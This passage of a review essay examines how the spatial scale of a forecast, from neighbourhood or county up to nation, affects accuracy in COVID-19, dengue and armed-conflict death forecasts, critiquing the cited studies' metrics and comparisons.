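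The ensemble's MAE, as a share of each county's usual hospital capacity, was typically larger and more variable in less populous counties. This was true of forecasts made 7, 14 and 21 days ahead.

Counted in patients instead, the errors would probably be larger in populous counties, simply because they have far more patients.

The comparison uses only median forecasts, because teams published different sets of intervals. A team that correctly gave a small county a wide interval therefore got no credit for it. In very small counties, where hospitals had 25 beds or fewer, some models had an error of exactly zero, which makes the ratio of two models' errors zero or infinite, so the pairwise ranking of models leaves out seven such counties.

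COVID NearTerm ranked first overall in pairwise comparisons but had no forecasts for the rural north of the state. Simple Growth ranked fourth overall but first in twelve counties. Columbia University's model ranked last overall, although it was better than average in Plumas and Inyo, two thinly populated counties. A county that chose a model by its statewide rank could therefore get one that performed poorly there, or find that the top-ranked model did not cover it.

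During the Omicron wave, most of the models tended to predict too few hospital patients, even though forecasters could use recent cases as a warning. Forecasts of case counts were also inaccurate.

### Counties, health districts and Virginia as a whole

Small areas do not always look worse when error is measured as a percentage. In *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*, Lynch and Gore (2021) used seven simple statistical methods to forecast cumulative cases in Virginia from 7 March to 22 April 2020. They made forecasts for counties, health districts and the state, one, three and seven days ahead.

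The most accurate combination was a moving-average method that used three days of data to forecast the next day. Its median error was 0.67 cases for counties, 3.07 for health districts and 17.43 for the state. The state's error was larger mainly because it had more cases, so Lynch and Gore used percentage errors to compare levels.

Percentage errors did not change consistently with spatial level. The "same as yesterday" method had significantly lower errors in counties than in health districts or the state. Five other methods sometimes had significantly higher errors in health districts than in counties, the state or both. The seventh method, which extrapolated the latest growth rate, had no significant differences between levels.

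"Same as yesterday" probably did so well in counties because the counts were cumulative. If a county has had five cases and reports no new ones the next day, the forecast is exactly right. If the state has had 1,000 cases and gains 100, the forecast is 9% too low. Early in an epidemic, many counties have days without new cases, but the state rarely does. The method's low county error would then reflect a lack of new cases rather than an ability to predict where the next ones will occur.

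The study answers question 1 for one state over less than seven weeks. Lynch and Gore also conclude that a state forecast divided among counties would probably be of little use, but they did not test question 2, whether a direct forecast for a small area is more accurate than a top-down one.

### Virus levels in wastewater

Wastewater data allow a comparison that does not depend on how many people get tested. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) made 133 weekly forecasts for the nation and four large regions from March 2022 to September 2024. They used 11 models and gave each only the latest ten weeks of data, so no model could learn from later waves.

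The forecast target was the CDC's wastewater viral activity level, an index rated "minimal" up to 1.5 and "very high" above 8. The table shows the MAE, in index points, of two of the better models. One, ARIMA, extrapolates from recent values and forecast errors. The other, an ensemble, averages three versions of a model that treats an epidemic as a series of overlapping waves.

| Area | ARIMA, two weeks ahead | Ensemble, three weeks ahead |
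|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Midwest | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Northeast | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| South | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| West | 0.79 | 0.84 |

National forecasts had the lowest error in both columns, as expected if regional ups and downs partly cancel. But their intervals were no more reliable than the regional ones. Three weeks ahead, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes for the nation, 86% in the Northeast, 83% in the Midwest and 90% in the West.

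Alhassan and colleagues describe the Northeast as the hardest region to forecast. One week ahead it clearly was, with an ARIMA error of 0.82, compared with 0.64 in the Midwest and 0.56 in the South. Two weeks ahead, ARIMA's errors were much closer together, and its error was slightly higher in the West than in the Northeast. Three weeks ahead, ARIMA's error in the Northeast jumped to 1.41, compared with 0.92 in the West and 0.86 in the South, but the ensemble did almost as well in the Northeast as in the Midwest. Possible reasons why the Northeast was harder to forecast include old sewers in which rainwater dilutes the sewage, and large numbers of commuters and tourists, but Alhassan and colleagues did not test these explanations.

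How the index is calculated also affects the comparison. CDC calculates how many standard deviations the virus concentration is above its baseline and then takes the exponential of that number. One standard deviation gives an index of 2.7, and two give 7.4. Forecasts for a region with higher peaks will therefore tend to have larger errors, even if the forecasters are equally skilful. The number of sampling sites also differed between regions and grew over time, from 209 nationally in September 2020 to more than 1,500 by December 2022.

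The evidence therefore suggests that national outcomes are easier to forecast than regional ones, but how much easier is uncertain. It also does not show whether a region's own forecast would be more accurate for that region than the national forecast.

### Adding up the counties

Gopalakrishnan, Pethe and colleagues (2021), from IBM and Tampa General Hospital in Florida, tested both bottom-up and top-down forecasts in *Globally local*. They fitted the same epidemic model to states, counties and clusters of counties. The model moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected without symptoms, infected with symptoms and recovered. Its transmission rate can change whenever the curve of daily cases bends sharply.

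Models of this kind assume that a population is well mixed, so that any resident is equally likely to meet any other. This assumption is poor for a county and much worse for a state. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared four weeks of forecasts across the levels to find out how much it reduces accuracy. Their data ran to 3 August 2020.

For question 3, whether a bottom-up forecast for a large area beats a direct one, they added up the county forecasts in each state and compared the total with the state model's forecast, using MAPE to measure error. They report both that the state model's error for cases was 30% higher and that adding up the counties lowered the error by 30%. These results do not quite agree. If the state model's error was 10%, the bottom-up error would be 7.7% by the first and 7% by the second.

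The group's second paper, *Adaptive Epidemic Forecasting and Community Risk Evaluation of COVID-19* (Gopalakrishnan, Navalekar and colleagues, 2021), supports the larger gain. It used a version of the model that included data on people's movements. On average, the state model's error for cases was 1.44 times that of the summed cluster forecasts, so using the clusters reduced the error by about 30%. For deaths, the ratio was only 1.1. In *Globally local*, too, the levels forecast deaths about equally well for the first two weeks.

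Bottom-up forecasts can be more accurate when cases rise in some parts of a state and fall in others, and case records show that different counties dominated state totals at different times. But reporting errors also contributed to the advantage of bottom-up forecasts. In California and Washington, the state forecasts became inaccurate after a large spike in the daily reports, while the summed cluster forecasts did not. A state model less sensitive to such spikes might have reduced the difference in accuracy.

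Summed forecasts for clusters of counties were about as accurate as summed forecasts for single counties, and sometimes slightly better. The group merged 3,132 counties into 685 clusters by joining those with many commuters between them. Early in the pandemic, official data showed no cases in the Bronx while cases soared in neighbouring boroughs. According to the second paper, the missing cases appeared in the figures for Westchester County. Merging neighbouring counties removes some errors of this kind. The second paper therefore recommends clusters while data are sparse, and single counties once cases are growing rapidly in each one.

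This is more direct evidence on question 3 than the comparison of Dante and DBM for influenza, because the same model produced both forecasts. But it comes from only one model, and the comparison by level seems to cover only one four-week period, at the end of the first summer wave. The advantage should shrink when every county moves in the same direction, as in the first weeks of Omicron.

### Dividing up the states

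To answer question 2, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues divided each state and cluster forecast among its counties in proportion to population. The table shows how many times larger the resulting error was than that of a direct county forecast.

| Target and method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, divided from state | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Cases, divided from cluster | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
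| Deaths, divided from state | 20.6 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Deaths, divided from cluster | 8.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Local forecasts were much more accurate than state forecasts divided among counties by population, but that is a weak baseline because it assumes that every county has the same rate of infection. Suppose a state expects 1,000 cases next week, and one county has 10% of its residents but only 3% of its recent cases. The county's forecast is 100 cases if the total is divided by population and 30 if it is divided by recent cases. If 33 cases occur, the first forecast is 203% too high and the second is 9% too low. An official who knows the county's latest figures would be unlikely to choose the first method, and the study did not test the second.

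MAPE also exaggerates this weakness, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage. A few counties with little infection can therefore raise the average error a great deal when the forecast assigns them a full share of the state's cases.

The figures for deaths need even more caution, because the model forecasts cumulative deaths. If a county has had 100 deaths and will have three more next week, a forecast of no further deaths is only 2.9% too low. If the top-down forecast assigns the county 160 deaths based on its share of the state's population, it is 55% too high, an error 19 times as large. A ratio of 20 can therefore arise without any skill in predicting new deaths, because the county forecast starts from the correct number of past deaths.

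The ratios fall as the forecast horizon lengthens, as the local advantage did for influenza in metropolitan areas. One reason may be that the gap between a county's cumulative deaths and its population share stays about the same, while the direct forecast's error grows each week.

In the group's second paper, dividing state forecasts among clusters of counties instead of single counties gave smaller ratios, 1.8 for cases and 9.3 for deaths. That makes sense if a cluster usually resembles its state more than a single county does. Together, the comparisons are good evidence that counties differed greatly from their states in 2020, but they do not establish how much a county's own epidemic model improves on a state forecast adjusted to local data.

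### Intensive care in Tampa

Tampa General Hospital used the county model. From April to November 2020, it received forecasts at least weekly for Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. In mid-June cases were rising fast, and the hospital had to decide whether to cancel planned operations and build a 40-bed overflow unit. The model forecast that intensive care demand would peak on 26 July and stay within capacity. The hospital continued planned operations and did not build the unit, and demand stayed below the roughly 350 intensive care beds available.

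Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report an average error of 5.9% for these one-week forecasts and estimate that a forecast based on the state model would have been off by almost 20%. They did not make that forecast, but multiplied 5.9% by 3.3, the ratio for cases in the average county. The 5.9% also covers all intensive care patients, including those without COVID-19, for whom the forecast was the average of the previous seven days and would have been the same with a state model. The case shows that a hospital could use a county forecast for a costly decision, but it does not show that a state forecast would have led to a different decision.

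### Neural networks trained on counties

County records may also help answer question 4, whether a model for a small area should learn from that area alone or from many. Neural networks usually need a lot of data, and a new disease offers no past seasons to train them on. *Adaptive County Level COVID-19 Forecast Models* (2020) tried to adapt a neural network designed for influenza to national and county COVID-19 data and found that it forecast poorly.

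A later network, FIGI-Net, uses the large number of counties to partly make up for the lack of a long history. *Fine-grained forecasting of COVID-19 trends at the county level* notes that most models use national or state data, which gives them less to learn from. A hundred days of data provide 100 values at the national level and 310,000 across 3,100 counties. Many of the county values repeat the same national wave, so they contain far less than 3,100 times as much information.

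FIGI-Net makes daily forecasts up to two weeks ahead. Its developers first train one network on broad patterns of infection across the country, then use it as the starting point for separate networks, each trained on a cluster of counties with similar case curves. The method is a compromise between a single pooled model and thousands of separate ones. Distant counties can share a cluster, whereas IBM's clusters group counties by commuting.

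The developers report that FIGI-Net forecast better than other neural networks at county, state and national level, and say it can anticipate sudden changes such as the start of an outbreak. That would address the main weakness of the Forecast Hub's models. But FIGI-Net differs from its competitors in its network design as well as in its use of county data, so the comparison does not show how much pooling contributed. A direct test would be to train the same network once on each county or cluster alone and once with the shared first stage, then compare the forecasts for the same weeks.

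## Dengue in Mexico, Colombia and Brazil

Dengue is a viral disease that *Aedes* mosquitoes carry from person to person. It spreads over shorter distances than influenza or COVID-19 because *Aedes aegypti*, the main carrier, seldom flies more than a few hundred metres. One part of a city can therefore have an outbreak while another has hardly any cases. The virus has four types, and a large outbreak leaves many residents immune for a time, so a town's risk depends partly on how many people caught dengue there in earlier years.

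Other causes affect whole countries. A presentation from The Global Health Network (2025) separates large-scale causes, such as the arrival of a new virus type or unusual weather, from small-scale ones, such as the number of susceptible residents and the local mosquito population. Only the errors from small-scale causes partly cancel out in a national total.

Dengue is highly seasonal, and many areas report no cases for months. The number of cases also varies widely from year to year. Mexico had more than 50,000 in 1997 and fewer than 2,000 in 2000. Twenty years of monthly data give a model 240 counts to learn from, but only 20 seasons and perhaps only a few large epidemics.

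### Thirty-nine models for Mexico

Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts*, forecast monthly dengue cases one to six months ahead for Mexico and for 17 of its 32 states. They included only states with reported cases in at least half of the months from 1985 to 2007. This rule excluded Sonora, Coahuila and San Luis Potosí, which had high typical yearly incidence because of sporadic outbreaks but no cases in most months. The results therefore apply to states where dengue is present for much of the year.

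The team fitted 39 models to each of the 18 series. Two used only long-run averages, 12 only weather, 16 only past cases, and nine both past cases and weather. The team initially trained the models on the first five years of data, then compared their forecasts for 1990–2007, refitting them every month. It kept 2008–2012 for a final test.

The structure that did best across all states and horizons compares each month with the same month a year earlier:

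**d_t = ln(cases_t + 1) − ln(cases_{t−12} + 1)**

**d_t = φ d_{t−1} + Φ₁(d_{t−12} − φ d_{t−13}) + Φ₂(d_{t−24} − φ d_{t−25}) + error**

The coefficient φ was positive in every state, so a month with more cases than a year earlier tends to precede another such month. If φ is 0.7 and last month had twice as many cases as the same month last year, the first term alone predicts 1.6 times last year's count for this month. Φ₁ and Φ₂ were negative in every state, so a season with a large increase tends to precede smaller ones. Johansson and colleagues attribute this to temporary immunity. If these terms subtract 0.15 on the log scale, the forecast drops from 1.6 to 1.4 times last year's count.

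Nationally, predicting the average for each calendar month gave an R² of about 0.24, so the forecasts explained about 24% of the variation in cases. One month ahead, the best national and state models rarely had an R² above 0.8, and accuracy fell quickly at longer horizons. Weather data added very little to models that already used past cases and the season.

Predicting dengue months ahead was difficult even for Mexico as a whole. In the final test, forecasts three months ahead missed many major epidemics and were too low in many places, particularly during the 2010 epidemic. The largest misses were in Jalisco and Nayarit. At three months ahead, the 95% intervals for the peak season generally ranged from few or no cases to more than the country or state had ever reported. Johansson and colleagues conclude that these models alone would be of little use to health officials more than a month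 ahead.

### Choosing one structure for every state

Before the final test, the team chose a "local" model for each place, the one of the 39 that had done best there in 1990–2007. They compared it with the "common" model, the structure shown above. The common model used the same form of equation in every state but had separate coefficients for each, so it was not a pooled model.

Averaged over all 18 series, the common model's error was about 0.1% lower than the local models' at one and two months, and more than 4% lower at three to six months. The local model was more accurate in most places at one and two months, but usually only slightly. Of the 108 combinations of place and horizon, the common model was at least 10% better in 17 and the local model in six.

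Overfitting probably explains part of this result. Suppose all 39 models were equally good for a state in the long run, and chance typically moved each model's measured error by 3%. The luckiest model would then look more than 6% better than the average one, and none of that advantage would last into the next five years. Averaging the errors over 18 series would reduce the typical chance effect to 0.7% and the luckiest model's lead to about 1.5%. In practice, luck matters less than in this example because many of the 39 models are similar, and averaging helps less because epidemics often affect several states together. But choosing a model from one state's record is still more likely to favor a lucky model than choosing from the average across series.

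Nine of the 17 states' local models included weather, but only Jalisco's clearly benefited from it in both periods. Michoacán's model, for example, used temperature, which had seemed to help before 2008, but the model did poorly in the final test.

The team's selection method also favoured the common model at long horizons. They chose each local model by its accuracy one to three months ahead, but the common model by its accuracy at all six horizons. A local model chosen for its accuracy six months ahead might have done better at that horizon. The fairest comparison is therefore at one and two months, where the two approaches were practically equal. For a state with more than 20 years of data, choosing its own model brought little benefit, but the evidence that it made forecasts worse is weaker than it appears from the 4% alone.

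### One forest or thirty in Colombia

Colombia's departments correspond roughly to Mexico's states. *Machine learning and dengue forecasting* (Zhao, Charland and colleagues, 2020) used only five years of weekly departmental data, from 2014 to 2018, but a much more flexible method. It covered 30 departments, leaving out Vaupés, which had only 30 confirmed cases in that time, and one island department where clouds often blocked the satellite images.

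Their method, a random forest, averages the forecasts of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of past weeks, and its forecast is the average outcome in weeks with similar conditions. The forest uses 53 predictors, including the last 12 weeks of cases, rainfall, temperature and vegetation, as well as population, income inequality and education.

The team trained one random forest for each department and one pooled forest on all 30. Comparing them directly tests whether pooling helps a small area (question 4). For one-week-ahead forecasts of 2018, each department's forest had 208 training examples, about four per predictor, while the pooled forest had 6,240.

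The table shows two tests. In the first, the team left out each year in turn and trained on the other four. The MAE for this test is in cases per week and appears to be an average over departments, since errors this small would be implausible for a national total. In the second, the team trained on 2014–2017, forecast 2018 and divided the MAE by that of ARIMA, a simpler model fitted only to each department's past cases. A ratio below 1 means a smaller error than ARIMA's.

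| Weeks ahead | MAE, local forests | MAE, pooled forest | Reduction from pooling | 2018 ratio, local forests | 2018 ratio, pooled forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.86 | 9.32 | 33% | 1.28 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 19.45 | 14.19 | 27% | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 24.10 | 20.29 | 16% | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 26.76 | 24.56 | 8% | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The pooled forest was more accurate at every horizon, both on average and in most departments. One reason is that a random forest cannot predict a number outside the range of its training data. If a department has never had more than 80 cases in a week, a forest trained only on that department cannot forecast 81, but a pooled forest can because its training data include departments with hundreds of cases. Zhao and colleagues also think that dengue has similar causes in different departments, so data from one department help to forecast cases in another.

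Pooling mattered so much partly because the forests needed a lot of data, as the comparison with ARIMA shows. The local forests did worse than ARIMA up to ten weeks ahead, although ARIMA also learned from only one department and didn't use weather or population. The pooled forest beat ARIMA by only 5% to 14%. A health office with a few years of its own data would have lost far more accuracy by choosing a complicated local model than a simple one.

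This also helps reconcile the Colombian and Mexican results. Mexico's models had few coefficients and at least 23 years of data before the final test, enough to estimate the coefficients reasonably well for each state. Colombia's random forests used 53 predictors but were trained on only four years of data, which included one exceptionally large outbreak.

Pooling did not solve the problem of very small counts, and both the pooled and unpooled forests did poorly in Guainía and Vichada, which have few residents and few cases. When dengue rose sharply at the end of 2018, the pooled forest's forecasts were too low, and more so at longer horizons. Pooling was still more accurate both in the test that left out each year in turn, which let the model learn from later years, and in the 2018 test, which did not.

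Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts*, combined mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models to forecast provincial cases one to three months ahead, and tested the combinations on past data from over 180 locations, including provinces in Brazil and Colombia. A test on this many locations can show whether a method works widely, which a test on 17 Mexican states or 30 Colombian departments cannot. But comparing methods within provinces does not show whether a province is a better unit for forecasting than a country or a city.

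### Infodengue and Brazil's municipalities

Brazil has dengue forecasts at several levels, for different purposes. The most local come from Infodengue, an alert system. The Oswaldo Cruz Foundation (Fiocruz), a public health research institute, and the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a university, started it in 2014. It reached 2,122 municipalities in its first six years and has monitored all 5,571 since 2021, according to *Pathfinder Infodengue*, by Oliveira, Araujo and colleagues. Every week it corrects recent counts for late reports, checks whether the weather favours transmission, compares cases with epidemic thresholds and makes short-term forecasts.

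The number of cases per area shows how difficult this is. The table divides Brazil's 1,436,034 probable cases in the 2022–23 season evenly among areas and weeks. The last column shows the Poisson noise that would remain even with a perfect model.

| Level | Areas | Average cases a week per area | Poisson noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 1 | 27,616 | 0.6% |
| States | 27 | 1,023 | 3.1% |
| Health districts | 118 | 234 | 6.5% |
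| Municipalities | 5,571 | 5 | 45% |

Real municipal counts are even harder to forecast, because cases are concentrated in a few months and in certain places. A municipality may have no cases for half the year and then 100 in a week. An alert that cases have passed a threshold can still be useful, even when the exact count is hard to predict.

A national system needs data that cover the whole country. Oliveira and colleagues considered counts from mosquito traps, which could give local information before people fall ill, but trapping methods differ from place to place and the counts don't cover the whole country. Infodengue used Twitter posts as an early signal until free access ended in 2023. It also switched from weather stations to satellite data for temperature and humidity, which reduced the gaps in places far from a station.

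Some evidence suggests that forecasts for groups of municipalities can work months ahead. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* examined forecasts for June 2014, when Brazil hosted the football World Cup. Researchers had made them three months earlier for Brazil's microregions, which are small groups of neighbouring municipalities. The forecasts identified 57% of the microregions that went on to have high dengue risk, compared with 33% for a forecast based on seasonal averages. Predicting high risk more often can raise this percentage, so the number of false alarms matters too. The evaluation covers only one month.

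### State forecasts for a whole season

Health officials need to plan for a dengue season before its first cases appear. The Brazilian Ministry of Health (2026) has commissioned forecasts from the Infodengue group since 2023. In 2024, Infodengue and Mosqlimate, a project on climate and mosquito-borne disease, began a yearly forecasting challenge for outside teams.

The first round set its targets at state level. In *Forecasting Arbovirus Diseases*, a presentation on the challenge, Flávio Codeço Coelho (2024), who leads Mosqlimate, says that knowing where the next epidemic will hit is important for allocating resources. A single national figure would not help with that. He does not explain there why the targets stop at states, but municipal data were available. Ganem, Vacaro and colleagues (2024), in *Mosqlimate*, describe a platform that already provides weekly cases by municipality and accepts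 city, state and national models. But forecasting every municipality would have required about 200 times as many forecasts from each team, mostly for places with very few cases.

According to Fiocruz, the 2024 round had ten test targets, two years in each of five states. Six teams took part. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that no model was consistently best across states and years. Performance varied most noticeably in 2024, when Brazil had its largest epidemic. The organisers therefore combined the models and produced 2025 forecasts for all 27 states.

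They trained one version of the combination on 2023, a year of medium to high transmission, and another on 2024, when transmission was high to very high. The table shows the median forecasts for five states, in cases per 100,000 people over the season.

| State | 2025 forecast, trained on 2023 | 2025 forecast, trained on 2024 | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraná | 5,111 | 17,374 | 5,872 |
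| Minas Gerais | 1,519 | 6,478 | 8,552 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 553 | 3,315 | 1,941 |
| Mato Grosso do Sul | 1,702 | 1,050 | 725 |
| Ceará | 186 | 186 | 153 |

The choice of training year greatly changed the forecasts for some states but made no difference in Ceará. Rio de Janeiro's forecast was six times higher in one version than in the other, and the higher version for Paraná implied a reported case for more than one resident in six. The two versions were meant as scenarios, so they did not have to agree, but an official in Rio de Janeiro would have had to judge which kind of year was coming to choose between them. More detailed local data would not necessarily have helped with that judgment.

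### The 2025 round

The second round was much larger. VectorByte's *Dengue Forecasting Challenge*, a training exercise built on that round's rules, explains that each team had to forecast weekly cases in all 27 states, giving a median and four prediction intervals. Teams first forecast three past seasons and then the coming one, 2025–26. Each season ran from October to the following October, but teams could use data only up to the middle of the year it began, so the forecasts reached from about 16 to 67 weeks past the last data.

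Coelho (2025), in *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*, reports that 15 teams submitted 19 models, of which 15 qualified for the final combination. To compare large and small states, the organisers added up a model's weekly WIS and divided the sum by the number of cases in the season:

**Normalised WIS = sum of weekly WIS / total cases**

If a model has a total WIS of 30,000 in a state with 100,000 cases, its normalised WIS is 0.3. Dividing by cases prevents São Paulo from dominating the results, but chance variation still tends to give small states worse scores. The same absolute error also gives a worse score in a quiet season than in a busy one, because it is divided by fewer cases.

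The organisers chose the five best models from the first two test seasons and combined them. In the third season, the combination was on average 12% more accurate than the best single model, and its performance varied less from state to state. Since that season played no part in choosing the five, this is good evidence for combining models. Individual models still had regional strengths. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks*, the centre's own model, which includes temperature, rainfall and drought, did especially well in the Northeast, Midwest and Southeast.

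For 2025–26 the challenge also included a forecast of the national total. Coelho told a webinar at the end of October 2025 that the combined forecast was 1.8 million probable cases, with 65–70% in the Southeast. The Brazilian Ministry of Health's *Nota Informativa no 12/2025* (2025) cited the challenge's report in its outlook for 2026.

The season was much quieter than forecast. Brazil recorded 392,816 probable cases from January to mid-June 2026, a period that includes the usual April peak, according to the Ministry of Health. Even if the rest of the season had added as many again, the total would have been less than half of the forecast. The forecast for the Southeast alone was about 1.2 million cases, three times the number recorded in the whole country by mid-June, so the error cannot have come only from a few small states. Although the central forecast was far too high, a wide enough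 interval could still have included the outcome.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center says that the challenge will continue in 2026, but its announcement does not mention any targets for cities.

### Adding up 118 health districts

Between states and municipalities, Brazil has 118 health districts. Each groups neighbouring municipalities in one state that share transport links and health services. Freitas, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*, forecast a full year of weekly cases for every district and added the results up to states and the nation. Their model uses only past cases. It assumes that a district's weekly count follows a negative binomial distribution, which allows for overdispersion, with expected value λ:

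**ln λ = district level + week effect + season effect**

The district level and the week effect describe a typical year, and the season effect raises or lowers case counts for the whole year. If a district usually has 50 cases in a certain week and the season effect triples them, λ is 150. Nobody knows the next season's effect, so the model simulates many possible values based on how much past seasons differed. The results show what to expect if next year resembles the years on record.

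The team tested the model on two seasons, using only data from before each one.

| Result | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Median national forecast | 980,013 | 1,070,672 |
| National level with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 2,371,785 | 2,221,557 |
| Cases observed | 1,436,034 | 6,454,020 |
| Districts above their own 10% level | 30 of 118 | 70 of 118 |

Brazil's national forecast for 2022–23 was reasonable, with cases above the median but well below the 10% level, the number that had a 10% chance of being exceeded. Forecasts for smaller areas were worse. About 12 districts should have exceeded their 10% level, but 30 did. Cases were exceptionally high in all three southern states and below the median in many northeastern states, so the errors partly cancelled in the national total. State totals also hid differences between districts. In Amazonas, one district had exceptionally many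 cases while the rest of the state was below its historical median.

Much less cancellation occurred in 2023–24. Most districts exceeded their 10% level, and national cases were almost three times the national 10% level. Freitas and colleagues point to the spread of dengue into new areas and to El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that changes the weather across South America.

The model treats the season effects of different districts as independent, although real epidemics tend to affect many districts in the same year. This makes the range for the national total too narrow, but matters less for single districts. Dante avoided this problem for influenza by simulating all states together.

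Short local records are another limitation. For the 2022–23 forecast, the model had only seven earlier seasons to estimate how much a district's cases vary from year to year. In southern Brazil, most of those seasons came before dengue was widespread. A pooled model, like the Colombian random forest, might have done better there by using data from places with longer histories of large epidemics, but the study did not test one.

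It also did not compare the summed forecasts with a model fitted directly to the national or state series, so it does not answer question 3. It is mainly useful for monitoring. If cases rise above a district's 10% level, officials know that the season is unusual for that district, even if the state total still looks normal.

### Neighbourhood forecasts in Singapore

Unlike most Brazilian municipalities, Singapore is a dense city where dengue is always present, doctors and laboratories must report cases, and the authorities map them by address. Chen, Ong and colleagues (2018) used such records in *Neighbourhood level real-time forecasting of dengue cases in tropical urban Singapore* to forecast which neighbourhoods would have the most dengue, so that officials could decide where to send mosquito-control teams.

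The forecasts came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little, with a separate model for each forecast horizon. The area under the curve measured how well they separated high-risk from low-risk neighbourhoods. It is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen high-risk neighbourhood above a randomly chosen low-risk one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forecasts scored above 0.80 up to a month ahead and above 0.75 at every horizon.

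These figures can't be compared with the errors from Mexico or Colombia, because ranking neighbourhoods is easier than predicting their exact counts. If the forecast is six cases in one neighbourhood and two in another, and the outcomes are three and one, inspectors still go to the right place. Part of the score may also reflect lasting differences, since some neighbourhoods have more mosquitoes or residents every year. But inspectors can visit only a small share of neighbourhoods at a time, and a reliable ranking is enough to choose which ones.

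## Deaths in armed conflict: countries and grid cells

Deaths in armed conflict are concentrated in a few places. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a forecasting model on these deaths, reports that about 40% of countries had at least one between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, which came second. Forecasters therefore have to deal with long runs of zeros and a few very large counts.

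The best evidence on how the accuracy of conflict-death forecasts changes with spatial resolution comes from VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. They invited other researchers to forecast deaths for countries, grid cells (small squares of land), or both.

### The VIEWS challenge

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 models from 13 teams. The models forecast the number of people killed each month in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) supplied the counts.

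Each forecast was a set of up to 1,000 possible death tolls, which together formed a probability distribution. A single number would have hidden the risk of escalation. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently.

Teams had data up to April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, three to 14 months ahead. Because one year gives little data for an evaluation, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. VIEWS planned to score the forecasts for past years against UCDP's final records and those for the future year against UCDP's provisional ones.

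### Squares instead of provinces

The country forecasts covered the whole world. The finer forecasts covered 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East, each 0.5 by 0.5 degrees. A cell is about 55 km on each side at the equator and about 45 km wide at 35 degrees north.

These cells do not follow administrative boundaries, so one cell can contain parts of several districts or of two countries, and no official is responsible for it. Even perfect cell forecasts would not add up exactly to perfect country forecasts, because the country data assign each death to the country where it happened, while the grid assigns the whole of a border cell to the country that covers most of it.

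The grid's main practical advantage is that its cells have the same boundaries in 1990 and 2025, even though states form and dissolve and governments redraw their provinces. Equal spacing also makes it simple to include fighting in neighbouring areas as a predictor, which is useful because violence tends to spread to nearby places. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, add that news-based records locate events accurately enough for cells of this size. The amount of violence that goes unreported is much harder to establish and varies from place to place.

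Some forecasters do use provinces. ACLED (2023), an organisation that collects data on political violence, forecasts the number of violent events for countries and for the administrative level just below them. Its worldwide forecast for December 2023 was 12,139 events, including battles, explosions and attacks on civilians. Provincial forecasts are easier for a government to act on, but errors measured in events cannot be compared with errors measured in deaths, because a battle counts as one event whether it kills one person or 500.

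The share of months with no deaths is 87% for countries and 99% for grid cells. Between 1990 and 2017, fewer than 0.4% of monthly cell records included any deaths. At that rate, if violence were spread evenly, each cell would have a month with deaths about once every 21 years.

### Forecasting from last year's violence

VIEWS compared the teams' models with several simple benchmarks. One always forecasts zero. Another draws from a Poisson distribution centered on the toll in the last month with data. A third draws at random from 20 years of past tolls across all places, which for cells is almost the same as forecasting zero.

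The most successful benchmark for countries was Conflictology, which treats the tolls of the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. If a country had no deaths in nine of those months and 10, 20 and 60 in the others, Conflictology gives zero a probability of 75% and each of the other tolls about 8%. For cells, a second version also uses the tolls of the eight surrounding cells, for a total of 108 values. VIEWS added Conflictology after the challenge had started, on its scoring committee's advice. One team, Drauz and Becker, had already entered a model based on the same idea.

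The main score was the CRPS, so the all-zero benchmark's average score equals the average death toll, which from 2018 to 2023 was 56.84 for countries and 0.45 for cells. As with disease counts, the score was lower for small areas only because each had fewer deaths.

The last-month benchmark is an even clearer example. In 2023 its CRPS was 679 for countries and 9.75 for cells. Multiplying each score by the number of units, roughly 190 countries and 13,110 cells, gives a total of about 130,000 deaths a month at both levels. Actual tolls were far lower, so nearly all of this error came from forecasting too many deaths, probably in much the same places at both levels. The two scores therefore reflect the same mistake, although they differ by a factor of 70. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the article, warns that comparing CRPS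 values across different test samples requires assumptions that are probably misleading.

Skill removes the difference in units:

**Skill = 1 − (CRPS of the forecast / CRPS of the all-zero forecast)**

The table shows the skill of Conflictology, calculated from the scores published in Hegre et al. and Mittermaier et al. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and a negative skill means forecasting zero everywhere would have been better.

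| Year | Countries | Cells | Cells, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40% | −33% | −2% |
| 2019 | 60% | −3% | 7% |
| 2020 | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| 2021 | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 2022 | −3% | 0% | 1% |
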